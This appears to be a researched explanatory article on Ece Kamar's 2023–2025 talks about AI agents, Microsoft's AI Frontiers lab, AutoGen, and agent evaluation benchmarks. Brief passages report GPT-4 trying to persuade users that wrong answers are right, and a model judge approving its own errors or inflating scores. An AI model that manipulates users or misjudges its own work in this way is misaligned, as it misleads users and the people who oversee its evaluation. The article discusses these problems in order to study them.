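# Ece Kamar's public talks on AI agents, 2023 to 2025

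## Kamar, the AI Frontiers lab and the record of her talks

Ece Kamar is a computer scientist who led AI Frontiers, a Microsoft lab for research on AI models and agents, while agents went from a specialist topic to a product. An agent carries out a task, such as booking a trip, rather than just answering a question as a chatbot does. It perceives its surroundings, chooses an action, sees the effect and repeats until the task is done. Kamar's lab made AutoGen, a free programming framework that lets several agents work on one problem. Between 2023 and 2025, she explained to researchers, business readers and podcast listeners what agents were, how well they worked and who should be in charge of them.

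### From a thesis on agents to GPT-4

Kamar's interest in AI agents predates the technology that made them famous. Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents* (2024) lists human-AI collaboration and multi-agent systems as the topics of her 2010 doctorate. She wrote it at Harvard under Barbara Grosz, and in From Startup to Exit's 2025 podcast episode *Building Responsible AI for the New Era*, she recalled that it involved experiments on what leads people to see an agent as a partner, and decision methods an agent could use to work out how best to support someone.

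She also worked with Grosz and a children's hospital at Stanford to design a multi-agent system for coordinating the care of patients with chronic diseases. It was never built because no software at the time could do the general reasoning it required. So Kamar already had a design for agents, lacking only that ability, when she came to large language models. Fifteen years after the original design, Microsoft researchers, again with Stanford, built something close to it. Their agents do background research and prepare cases for tumour boards, meetings where specialists discuss difficult cancer patients.

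Kamar joined Microsoft Research after internships there, drawn by Eric Horvitz's papers. She spent her first years working on the large amounts of data collected through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. When deep learning became popular, she studied how such data affects a model's behavior. This led her to work on fairness, reliability and safety, which Microsoft calls responsible AI. One problem she examined was that face recognition error rates differed by race and gender. Microsoft describes her as a technical advisor to Aether, its committee on AI and ethics. Her Microsoft Research biography also lists teaching affiliations with the University of Washington and Sabancı University in Istanbul.

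On Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Frontiers*, Kamar described the work she and her colleagues did with GPT-4 in the months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. They began by playing with the model and writing down what it could and could not do, then moved from these individual cases to general risks. One was hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. Another she called manipulation: the model was poor at detecting gaps in its knowledge, could not indicate them, and might try to convince the user that a wrong answer was right. The team then worked with others at Microsoft on remedies, including content filters and more careful instructions to the model.

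She also became an enthusiast during those months. She co-wrote a widely read paper arguing that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and she said on From Startup to Exit that three months earlier she would have thought it crazy to write about AGI at all. Her talks reflect both pieces of work, combining large hopes for the technology with detailed accounts of how it goes wrong.

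### The appearances, in order

- 13 April 2023: the Microsoft Research Podcast, in the episode Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). The host was Ashley Llorens, an executive of Microsoft Research. Kamar, then deputy director of its Redmond lab, spoke about the difference between a model and a system and about the limits of GPT-4.
- 30 January 2024: the first Microsoft Research Forum, a series in which Microsoft Research presents its work to a wider research community. Llorens chaired the panel, with Kamar, Sébastien Bubeck and Ahmed Awadallah. They discussed small language models, orchestration, evaluation and the purpose of the new lab.
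- June 2024: an expo keynote at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, under the title *Phase Transition in AI* (Kamar). Her subject was the gap between what GPT-4 promised and what real applications need.
- 17 October 2024: Eye on A.I. (2024), the podcast of Craig S. Smith, a longtime New York Times journalist. The conversation covered AutoGen, very large groups of agents, and the risks when agents deal with one another.
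- 12 December 2024: an interview with Tech Brew, a technology news site for business readers, on what stood in the way of wider use. Patrick Kulp asked the questions, according to the newsletter *Promising agents*, by Kulp, Grzelewski and Saunders.
- Spring 2025: Microsoft's *Decoding agents*, an interview for business leaders in the company's WorkLab series, on what agents are and how a team should come to trust them. It carries no date, but Kamar mentions the Analyst agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot as new.
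- Late May 2025: From Startup to Exit, a podcast of the entrepreneurs' network TiE Seattle, with Shirish Nadkarni and Gowri Shankar. This is the longest and most personal of the conversations. It too is undated, but Kamar places Microsoft's Build conference in the previous week.

The record of Kamar's wording is more reliable for some venues than others. The 2023 podcast, the Forum panel and From Startup to Exit have full transcripts. The last is a poor machine transcript that renders AutoGen as "Auditogen" and a tumour board as a "humor board", so its figures and names need care. The Tech Brew and WorkLab interviews are edited questions and answers, reliable for her views and a little less so for her exact words. Eye on A.I. has a recording, a summary and a list of timestamps. The CVPR keynote has only an abstract, which shows her topics but little of what she claimed.

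### What the lab was for

Microsoft founded AI Frontiers in October 2023, according to an earlier version of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page. Kamar explained its purpose three months later at the Forum. In Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), she calls it a "mission-focused AI lab" whose mission is "expanding the frontiers of AI capabilities". Industrial research labs usually let their staff follow separate interests, but hers was to pick a few directions, coordinate the work on them, and keep asking whether they were still the right ones. Bubeck's reason was that nobody knew where AI would be in ten years, so planning that far ahead was meaningless.

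That one-line mission doesn't mention safety, though she mentioned it elsewhere that day. In the written version of July 2024, in Microsoft Research's *Mission of AI Frontiers*, the lab's aim was to "expand the pareto frontier of AI capabilities, efficiency, and safety". A Pareto frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, where improving one quality means losing some of another. Expanding it means improving at least one of the three without worsening the others. By April 2026 the lab had rewritten its mission around agents, describing an "agent-native lens" on the world and people and agents living and working side by side. Reliability had become one of its three research areas, and the mission no longer included the word "safety".

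### Open release, and the two camps

Kamar's main argument for giving the lab's work away was that more people could then study it. She told the Forum that models that reasoned about as well as Phi and Orca, the lab's two families of small language models, had been much larger and were "black boxes to the research community". A university group can run a small model itself and examine how it works. The lab offered its models under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and change them. Kamar invited academics to find out why the models reasoned better, how to control them, and how to change the training data to reduce bias and toxicity. She said ideas for making AI responsible would then come from "the whole world", not just the few people with access.

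The lab also learned from people who used its tools. Awadallah reported that AutoGen's users had begun adding safeguard agents to check the other agents' work. By 2025 Kamar was also arguing that open models gave developers a choice of cheap, specialised tools (she put Microsoft's catalogue at 1,800 models) and that labs learned from each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published how it built R1, its reasoning model. Kamar's team applied the idea to a model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and she said it matched a model 50 times its size in some cases.

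At the Forum, Kamar said of "all of the works", including Phi, Orca and AutoGen, that "we release them". This was an overstatement. Earlier in the same discussion, Awadallah had explained that the team never released the first Orca because it had no agreed way of doing so safely. Microsoft afterwards drew up a review that every release had to pass, which was probably the right policy.

Her argument also leaves out the people who might misuse an open model and considers only the researchers who will improve it. This matters because no company can recall a model once others have downloaded it. She knew about the problem, having said in the 2023 podcast that what others built with models like GPT-4 would matter a great deal to society. The omission perhaps mattered little for Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, but the case for opening a stronger model would need to address misuse.

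In making this case, Kamar said that "there cannot be any camps about stopping AI versus going as fast as ...". The task, she said, was to build AI with responsibility as a core part of the innovation. This position is less neutral than it sounds, because people who want development to stop are questioning whether to build AI at all, and her reply only addresses how to build it. She gave no argument against a halt on the panel, and minutes earlier she had promised that her lab would pursue its mission "with speed and agility".

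### Speaking for a seller

Kamar's position at Microsoft is relevant to how her talks should be read, because the company was selling agents while she explained them. Tech Brew noted that Microsoft had turned AutoGen into a low-code studio, which lets businesses build agents with little programming. Kamar said at the Forum that the lab's research directions came out of work with product groups. Three of the seven appearances ran on Microsoft's own channels, and in two of those a colleague asked the questions. A sceptical host might have pressed her on the first Orca.

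Kamar promoted agents more cautiously than Microsoft did in its sales pitch. In The National's *Inside Microsoft's big bet on AI agents* (2025), the pitch to customers was that an agent could do the job "wherever you need a human to validate, check or cross reference something", such as in insurance claims and invoices. Two months earlier, Kamar had told Tech Brew that people must oversee agents until they perform almost perfectly, and that the best agents her lab could build still failed at most of the tasks it set them. An executive has little to gain from volunteering this, which is a reason to give that admission some weight. The same reason doesn't apply to her forecasts of how agents would spread through companies, because they were also forecasts of her employer's sales.

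### The move to Microsoft AI

AI Frontiers moved from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, a much larger division, in September 2026. By then, Microsoft was putting great effort into its own models. A few weeks before the move, Ali Farhadi, the leader of the company's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency.

There are two accounts of the move. The official one is a notice dated 14 September on Microsoft Research's current *AI Frontiers* page. The lab says there that it will "pursue our same goal" of research on agents and models, and calls Microsoft AI "a natural fit" because that division is interested in AI that serves people.

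The other comes from John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped found the lab and has since left the company. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, published on 6 November, Langford (2026) recalls that he and others wanted the lab because, after ChatGPT, a lone researcher with a clever idea could no longer assemble the comparisons needed to show its worth before a better-supported group overtook him. A coordinated lab of about 50 people could compete, and in his view it did, although it was often short of computing power. He wrote of Microsoft AI, "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research", and he saw plenty of evidence that the division did not really want the newcomers.

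Langford grants that larger models are better and that the returns to scale are easier to predict. He objects that Microsoft AI pursued scale alone instead of balancing it against getting more out of a model of a given size, which was the aim of some of his group's work. He cites experiments at ByteDance which suggest that a variant of one of the group's designs might equal a model twice as large. He points out that halving the cost of training and running models is worth a great deal to an industry with investments approaching a trillion dollars.

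Langford has a grievance, and no second source confirms what he reports about the division's attitude. But he was there, and the official notice is a statement of intent from the first days of the merger. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) rightly notes that he never specifies whether "over" refers to the group he helped to organise or to the whole lab. His account and the notice may both be true, since a lab can keep its name and projects after the people who shaped it have left. In 2024 Kamar had counted it as an advantage that the lab sat inside Microsoft Research, close to colleagues who could pursue riskier and slower work, and that arrangement has certainly ended.

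Kamar's own position is unclear. EconoTimes reported in mid-November that the lab's page listed her as corporate vice president and lab director, but the page may have been out of date. Langford wrote that every other member of the founding leadership "seems to have come to a similar conclusion" to his own, but he did not name them.

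## What Kamar means by an agent

### Models and systems

Kamar's account of agents starts from the difference between a model and a system. A model is a program learned from data that maps inputs to outputs. GPT-4, for example, takes in text and produces the text that should follow. On a Microsoft Research podcast in April 2023, Kamar said that models "don't really have a purpose" and only try to replicate their training data. A system has a purpose because people build it to do something for somebody, and the model is one of its components. She cared most about the system that also included the user, because she wanted to know how well the person and the machine worked together.

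Kamar's team had two main ways of turning GPT-4 into part of a system. One was grounding, which means giving the model relevant material to base its output on. For web search, Microsoft gave GPT-4 the top search results as context, and the answers became more accurate. For an email, the material could be the user's earlier messages to the same person, or an outline the two had already discussed. Grounding doesn't change the model, so the system has to supply the material again the next time.

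The other was prompting, or instructing the model in ordinary language. Developers used to communicate with a model by labelling examples true or false. Now they could tell it to cite a source whenever it stated a fact. Kamar said this pushed the model towards claims that had a source and gave users a link to check.

She called natural language "not a perfect specification", because a prompt leaves out much of what the writer wants, and often the writer doesn't know it yet. In her example, she asks for an email to her host, Ashley Llorens, reads the draft, and only then notices that it should leave out one subject and take a different tone. She described this process of adding to the specification with each correction as "almost like trial and error", and doubted it was how people would eventually talk to AI systems. Developers were still working this way three years later. When Microsoft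 (2026) launched version 1.0 of its current agent framework in April, the sample code defined one agent with the instruction "You are a concise copywriter" and a request for a punchy sentence.

### The definitions of 2023 and 2025

Llorens also asked Kamar about agents. She replied that the word comes from agency, which for AI systems means that "they are aware, they can act, and they can learn". She said that awareness covers the user's needs and goals as well as facts about the world, and that the system acts on the user's behalf and under the user's control. To learn to act better, it needs a reward signal based on the value people get from it.

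For Microsoft's WorkLab series in 2025, Kamar defined an agent in the now familiar way, as a system that perceives, chooses an action and checks its effect, repeating these steps until the task is complete.

A plain chatbot meets neither definition. It works from what the user has typed, can only produce text, and then waits for another question. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, came closer in 2023. It suggested code as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. But Kamar complained that it understood little about the programmer's habits and didn't learn from feedback. It also failed the loop test, because the programmer decided what happened after each suggestion.

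A web-browsing agent can meet the 2025 definition without meeting the 2023 one. To book a hotel, it reads a page, clicks a button, reads the next page and chooses the next click, which is the loop described in the 2025 definition. But if it retains nothing from one booking to the next, it hasn't learned, so it isn't an agent under the 2023 definition. Taken strictly, the 2023 definition meant that there were no agents in January 2024, when Kamar told the Research Forum that even the best AI systems did not learn from their interactions. Yet in the same discussion she called the parts of AutoGen agents, describing them as "intelligences that can prompt different models with different strategies and personas".

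Learning seems to have dropped out of Kamar's definition in late 2024. The host's summary of her October appearance on Eye on A.I. described agents that "perceive, learn, and carry out complex tasks". A month later, Ray quoted her in *AI agents* on the need for a system to perceive a change and act on it. Her emphasis on independence changed too. In 2023 she said her team was not building agents to act independently in the world, but on From Startup to Exit in 2025 she named autonomy as one of the things that separate agents from chatbots.

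The later definition is easier to apply, since anyone can check whether a system meets it by watching the system work. It also fit products already on sale. Kamar still wanted systems to learn, but by then she treated learning as a future improvement.

### The pyramid

At the January 2024 Forum, Kamar arranged her lab's projects as an "intelligent pyramid". The base consisted of general models such as Phi, which would sit in a library alongside GPT-4 and others. In Microsoft Research's panel transcript, Sébastien Bubeck attributed Phi's performance to training text as dense in reasoning as a textbook. He said this cut the computing needed to reach a given level by a factor of a thousand.

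The next layer was specialisation, which the Orca team worked on. A large model generates step-by-step solutions to many kinds of task, and a small model trains on them. Ahmed Awadallah stressed that this taught the small model how to approach a task but gave it no new knowledge. The top layer was multi-agent orchestration, in which several agents with different roles solve one task. The lab had AutoGen for this.

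Kamar also wanted user feedback and evaluation at every layer. Feedback should improve each layer, and evaluation should measure the models separately as well as the whole stack. She compared evaluation to headlights, which a lab needs when it is moving fast.

The pyramid explains why she never treated a better model as enough on its own. But she presented the layers as adding to one another and didn't discuss what would happen if a lower layer took over the work of a higher one, as had begun to happen by the end of that year.

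### How AutoGen splits a task

Kamar's WorkLab example was a request to find some data, analyse it for trends and put the results into PowerPoint. The request goes to an orchestrator, the agent that splits a task into steps, assigns them and combines the results. The orchestrator might first get the figures from an agent with access to the company's database, then pass them to an agent that can write and run code to look for trends. If the code fails, that agent gets the error message and tries again. The orchestrator sends the findings to an agent that makes slides, then returns the finished deck to the user. Each agent has its own prompt and a model behind it. Kamar named only the steps and the orchestrator, so a developer could divide the work differently.

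An early mistake can go unnoticed. If the database agent fetches the wrong year's sales, the other agents may do careful work on the wrong figures, and the slides will still look fine. So the orchestrator, or an extra agent that checks the others, has to compare the results with the original request.

Wu, Bansal and colleagues published the design in *AutoGen* in August 2023, two months before Microsoft founded the lab. Kamar was not an author, but they thanked her in the acknowledgements. The design represents every such workflow as a conversation. Any agent can send and receive messages, and may be backed by a language model, a tool, a person or a mixture of these. An agent replies to each message automatically unless a stopping condition holds, so the conversation can proceed without a central controller. Developers can also add a manager that chooses the next speaker. They control the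 agents partly in Python and partly in plain English, and can have the system ask for human input at every turn or not at all.

The paper's best-known result is on MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems. AutoGen solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. But only AutoGen could run Python code, so some or all of the gain may have come from the ability to calculate, which weakens the result as evidence for teams.

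Wu and colleagues also tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. Two agents completed 54% of the tasks, the same as ReAct, an existing method that uses one agent. Adding a third agent raised this to 69%. The third agent supplied basic facts, such as that you must take an object before you can examine it, at the start and whenever the assistant repeated an action three times. The researchers had chosen these facts by studying failed attempts. Dividing the work between two agents had not improved on ReAct, so the improvement came from information the other agents had not been using.

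The AutoGen paper's most direct test of divided labour used a program that answers questions about supply chains. One agent wrote code and another, the Safeguard, checked whether it was safe to run. The test compared this arrangement with a single agent doing both jobs on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate checker improved the F1 score for spotting unsafe code, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, by 35% with GPT-3.5 but only 8% with GPT-4, the stronger model. AutoGen also cut the core program from over 430 lines to 100, which was useful to developers regardless of any effect on accuracy.

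### When one agent can do the planning

Kamar herself raised the main objection to using a team of agents. In December 2024 she told Tech Brew that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could do "by default" some of the reasoning for which her lab had used orchestration. If a model can split up a task itself, a developer may not need several agents.

She replied that agents were becoming "persistent entities". Organisations were creating them to represent different kinds of expertise, she said, and somebody would have to coordinate them. In 2025 she gave marketing, sales and legal agents as examples. At the Forum, she had argued for using several agents because even the best model could not reliably do a complex task from a prompt. In her reply, she largely gave up that argument and instead defended orchestration as a way to organise knowledge.

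Later studies suggest that she was right to concede it. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens, the fragments of text a model produces while reasoning. On questions that require several linked facts, the single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families. Their explanation draws on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. An agent that reads another agent's summary of a source therefore gets no more information about the source than the other agent had. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, or when the team uses more computing power. Their findings are therefore compatible with Kamar's claim, also made to Tech Brew, that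 several agents can overcome some limits of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

Cost explains many of the earlier successes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many single answers would use as many tokens as a debate in which K agents talk for T rounds:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. The first term is the number of calls, and the second accounts for reading other agents' messages. For five agents and two rounds, with prompts and answers of equal length, the total is 20. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a majority vote over 20 independent answers from one model, but many studies compare it with only one answer.

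Comparing a team of agents with repeated sampling instead of a single answer can reverse a result. In one set of experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analyses, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%, but a vote on the answers the five agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Across the nine studies in the audit, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, and in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling.

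Teams do help on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides well into parts, to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. In Kamar's slides example, the analysis may divide into parts, but the three main steps must happen in order.

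An orchestrator also limited errors, which grew 4.4-fold when it checked the agents' work, compared with 17.2-fold when they worked independently. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task set. That figure is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in performance. Still, it fits the shrinking benefit of AutoGen's Safeguard and suggests that teams of agents will help with fewer tasks as models improve.

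The best case for teams may be very long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a proof that a team's relative advantage grows without bound as a task gets deeper. It also describes a system that completed a million steps without error by giving each step its own subtask. The two sides reach different conclusions partly because they assume different things about computing, context and communication.

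Kamar's expert agents hold different evidence, which the agents in AutoGen's early teams often did not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that talking can add information only when the agents' evidence differs. Several personas given the same prompt have nothing new to tell each other, whereas a legal agent and a sales agent with separate files do. Agents with different evidence must still use it well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among debating agents in an experiment, they did worse than random guessing among the four options.

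A simpler alternative is to give one capable agent both sets of files. A company might have good reasons not to, such as confidentiality or the volume of files. Kamar's reply is convincing in those cases, but they depend on how an organisation keeps its knowledge and don't show that teams reason better.

AutoGen did not remain Microsoft's main framework. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4*, the company redesigned it after users asked for reusable agents, easier debugging and better scaling. In October 2025 Microsoft moved AutoGen into maintenance mode, telling VentureBeat that it would fix bugs but not invest in new features. Microsoft's *AutoGen* page now describes the project as "community managed".

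AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, combines its ideas with those of Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. Microsoft kept the main orchestration patterns, including group chat and the one from Magentic-One, the lab's later team of agents. Developers can also add a complete coding agent, such as Claude Code, to a team and let it plan its own work. This is close to the future Kamar described to Tech Brew, in which orchestration joins capable agents together.

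### Small models for particular jobs

Kamar also argued that agents with different jobs don't need the same model. An agent that uses the web and one that helps doctors need different abilities, she told Tech Brew, and a model that could serve both would have to be very large. If developers know which abilities an agent needs, they can train a small model for those alone.

Her lab's OmniParser supports part of this claim. It is a model of about 100 million parameters that finds the buttons and text boxes on a screen, but a larger, general language model still chooses what to do with them.

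Fara-7B, which Microsoft released in November 2025, is a better test because one small model does the whole task. It has seven billion parameters, looks at screenshots of a browser, and chooses where to click and what to type. In Microsoft's own tests it did slightly better than OpenAI's computer-use model on WebVoyager, a common set of web tasks, and worse on the harder Online-Mind2Web. So Kamar was right that a small model can power a useful agent for a narrow job, though such a model won't always match a larger one. Microsoft also relied on larger models to train Fara-7B, using demonstrations from a multi-agent system much as Orca had learned from GPT-4, but the finished model runs without other agents.

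### Memory and learning from users

Kamar's most frequent complaint was that AI systems did not learn about the people who used them. In 2023 she gave the example of a programmer who wants colleagues to be able to read her code after she leaves a project. Copilot had no record of that preference. At the Forum she called deployed systems "static" because daily use by millions of people neither improved them nor helped them understand their users. In December 2024 she said that an agent given a familiar task should use the feedback it received the last time, and that this was also how people would come to trust it.

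Memory and learning are separate problems. A system can provide memory by saving text from earlier sessions and adding the relevant parts to a later prompt. This grounds the model in the user's own history without changing the model. The hard part is choosing what to retrieve. Sam Schillace, Microsoft's deputy chief technology officer, told Ray in 2024 that each prompt was "in a vacuum" and that a system might retrieve the wrong memory. His team was experimenting with dividing interactions into pieces and linking them by relevance.

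By April 2026 this kind of memory was a standard component. Microsoft's Agent Framework could store conversations and individual facts in any of several databases and search them by similarity of meaning. A developer could build a Copilot-like assistant that saved the preference for readable code and retrieved it for the next project.

Learning in Kamar's stronger sense, where the system itself becomes more capable with use, had progressed less. One approach is to keep training the model on what its users do. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* introduces Engram, a start-up that wants to build a team's knowledge into the model's parameters, so that the model knows the company as a long-serving employee would. Sequoia calls this premise "contrarian", which suggests that most developers were still relying on stored text. Training on users' work is also harder to undo, because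 a bad habit in the parameters is difficult to find and remove, whereas a user can delete a mistaken note. Kamar had asked in 2024 for learning that was "transparent, understandable, and reliable".

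## How agents should be tested and how far they fell short

### After the test set

Machine learning developers used to have a standard way to test a model. They collected labelled examples, trained the model on most of them and tested it on the rest. Because the model had never seen the test examples, the share it got right was a fair estimate of how it would perform in use, and developers could compute it for every version from the first day. On Microsoft Research's podcast in April 2023, Kamar said this was "no longer the case with these generative models".

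Her reason was that people now built applications by writing prompts, without collecting training data, so they had no data to hold back for testing. Generated text is also harder to score than a label, which is either right or wrong, though she didn't spell this out. A good email can be written in many ways, and no formula can score them all.

Test sets are still used where answers are short. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) published 466 questions for AI assistants in *GAIA* and kept the answers to 300 of them secret. A program can mark responses because each question has one correct answer, usually a number or a few words, whereas most requests to chatbots don't.

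Kamar's alternative was to use the model to test itself. Her team took common queries, had GPT-4 simulate dialogues around them, and had it check the dialogues for a particular risk, such as hallucination. This produced many test cases. People reviewed the results because, she said, the model could be wrong both in what it generated and in what it approved.

She also wanted more attention given to errors that could hurt people, such as a search engine giving wrong guidance on a critical health question. For these she relied on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Simulated dialogues can show how often a common error occurs, while red teamers look for rare and serious ones. If they find none, they may have missed the query that would have exposed one.

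Kamar traced hallucination partly to the training data. A model learns from a large part of the internet, has no up-to-date information and can't tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Users also want it to invent when they ask for a new poem but not when they ask for a fact, so a developer has to work out which purpose applies and instruct the model accordingly.

Manipulation, Kamar's term for a model persuading the user of a wrong answer, is harder to test for. The word suggests intent, but overconfidence alone would produce the same dialogue. The problem shows most clearly when the user pushes back, so a single question and answer may miss it, which is a good reason to test with whole dialogues. A model that defends its mistakes to a user may also approve them when it acts as the checker, which casts doubt on the second half of her method.

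### Whether a model can judge a model

Mialon and colleagues made a more general form of this objection. They argued that a model used as a judge has to be stronger than the model it marks, so nobody can use one on the newest and best model. The judge's own faults, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, can also distort the results in ways that are hard to notice. In Kamar's pipeline, GPT-4 marked GPT-4's output, so if it had learned something false about a drug, it could write the error into a dialogue and then approve it. Human reviewers can catch such errors only if they read dialogues that the model approved as well as those it flagged.

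The objection is somewhat weaker when the judge has information that the other model lacked, such as the correct answer, but even that may not be enough. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o the correct answer and had it criticise its own attempts without revealing that answer. The criticism helped it with small route-planning problems. On competition mathematics, it gained less from the criticism than from making many independent attempts and having a perfect checker pick the best. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was worse at spotting flaws in mathematical solutions. The experiment tested whether it could give useful criticism, which is harder than judging an answer right or wrong.

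Test designers still used model judges in late 2026, but they limited what the judges could decide. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short list of human-written criteria to each of 300 web tasks. A program first checks the website's records, for example to see whether a booking exists. Its result is final when a criterion has one unambiguous outcome. For other criteria, if the program finds nothing, a second program looks for expected patterns in the agent's clicks and page visits, and after that a language model decides. These later graders can change a fail to a pass but not the reverse, so a lenient model judge would raise scores.

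Checking programs make mistakes too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, recommends an audited version of WebArena, an older set of web tasks, because it fixes faults in the original's checkers and instructions. So Kamar's insistence on human review applies to checking programs as well as model judges.

### Measuring the model and measuring the system

At the Research Forum in January 2024, Ashley Llorens asked Kamar about testing a model's general intelligence and testing a finished system in use. In Microsoft Research's transcript, Kamar calls this a spectrum and says the right test depends on the question. A lab has to test the models themselves to see how they are improving. To learn how to build reliable systems, it has to test the whole stack, including the prompts and the orchestration, and find out what each piece adds.

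Just before Llorens's question, Kamar compared evaluation to headlights, saying her lab needed to see where it was going and how far it had come. She wanted to reinvent evaluation as well as use the existing benchmarks.

WebArena scores show how much an agent's results depend on the system built around its model. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, GPT-4o completed 13.1% of the tasks in a model-only baseline. One system using the same model completed 19.2%, and another, WebOperator, completed 54.6%. A buyer who knew only that an agent ran on GPT-4o could have been wrong about its success rate by a factor of four. Kamar was right to want both kinds of test, because a developer can't tell from a whole-system score which part to improve.

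### What Eureka found

Kamar's lab released Eureka, its own evaluation framework, in September 2024. It consists of eight benchmarks, four of which use images, and free software for running tests. Eureka tests models, so it covers only the first half of her distinction.

Several recent models scored above 85% on many popular benchmarks, which left little room to compare models or study their failures. In *Eureka*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore chose, as a rule of thumb, benchmarks or important parts of benchmarks on which all or about half of the models scored below 80%. They tested 12 models, broke down the results by type of problem, and found that no model was best overall.

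The Kitab benchmark measures hallucination using requests for information that meets certain conditions, such as a given author's books from a given period. The researchers observed cases where less than 55% of what a model listed met the conditions and cases where it found less than 25% of the correct items. More than 20% of the output could be irrelevant, possibly because the model had made it up.

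They also ran each prompt three times with the models' randomness setting at zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro still gave inconsistent answers to 26% of a sample of questions that combine text and images. Its score within a subject moved by only 1 to 4 percentage points because changes from right to wrong largely cancelled out changes from wrong to right, but that doesn't help a user who has only one question.

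Model updates had a similar effect. In 2023 Llorens asked Kamar whether people would have to relearn prompting with each new model. She said ideally not, and wanted developers to judge models on this sort of consistency as well as on accuracy. In Eureka's tests of the Claude, GPT and Llama families, there were several cases where a newer model failed on more than 10% of the examples its predecessor had got right or handled better, and in some categories the losses outnumbered the gains. Developers who upgrade because of a higher average score may therefore find that their application has got worse.

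### More computing for each answer

In the lab's 2025 study, Balachandran and colleagues examined how much models gain when they use more computing power to answer a question, a technique called inference-time scaling. Kamar was not an author, but they thanked her for her guidance. They compared four conventional models with five reasoning models, including o1 and DeepSeek R1. The eight sets of problems covered mathematics, science, calendar planning, mazes, maps and two kinds of puzzle that become very hard as they grow. They usually ran each problem five times.

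Reasoning models did better on every kind of task, but the gains varied by task and shrank as problems got harder. Longer answers weren't always better. On the 2025 papers of a US mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within about 3 points of each other, though R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

On an easy set of travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a group of places, repeated attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 42% to 95%, close to o1's score. On a hard set, GPT-4o made no significant progress even with up to 256 attempts.

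The 95% figure depends on a perfect checker that already has the best route and accepts any attempt that finds it, so it measures the model's best attempt. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*ⁿ. For a problem it solves half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success and a 3% chance of succeeding every time. Balachandran and colleagues found that the worst of five answers scored 10 to 20 points below the average. Users who can't check the answer are closer to the second case than the first, so the study's call for better checkers matters as much for them as for researchers.

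### The 30 to 35% figure

Kamar gave her best-known figure in December 2024, when she told Tech Brew that even the best systems her organisation was building could do "let's say, 30% to 35%" of benchmark tasks "in reliable ways", compared with about 85% for a person. She said her organisation used agentic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of multi-step tasks, to measure how well agents did what people wanted, but she didn't name one.

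The most likely source is Magentic-One, a team of agents that the lab had published a month earlier, with Kamar among the authors. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an orchestrator that keeps two written records. One contains known facts, things to look up, guesses and a plan, and the other tracks progress. At each step the orchestrator answers five questions, including whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself and which agent should act next. After more than two stalls, it works out what went wrong, revises the plan and starts again. Four other agents browse the web, read files, write code and run it. When the researchers replaced this orchestrator with one that only chose the next speaker, performance on GAIA fell by 31%.

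They tested Magentic-One on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Example task | Magentic-One | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east | 38.0% | 92.0% |
| WebArena | Count a forum user's comments that have more downvotes than upvotes | 32.8% | 78.2% |
| AssistantBench | Find supermarkets near a Chicago park that sell a ready-made salad for under $15 | 27.7% | no figure |

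Magentic-One's three scores average 32.8%, and the two human scores average 85.1%. Both averages closely match what Kamar told Tech Brew, so she was probably summarising these results.

If so, the summary was rough, because AssistantBench gives partial credit. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) uses a scoring rule for numbers that gives about 0.7 of a point to an answer of half the true value. Magentic-One's 28% average would therefore include partial credit, since it matched the reference answer exactly in only 13.3% of the tasks.

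The human figure is also less reliable than it looks. *WebArena* (2023) reports a 78.24% success rate for people, and *WebATLAS* (2025) attributes the shortfall to impossible tasks. If so, part of the 15% that people failed reflects faults in the test.

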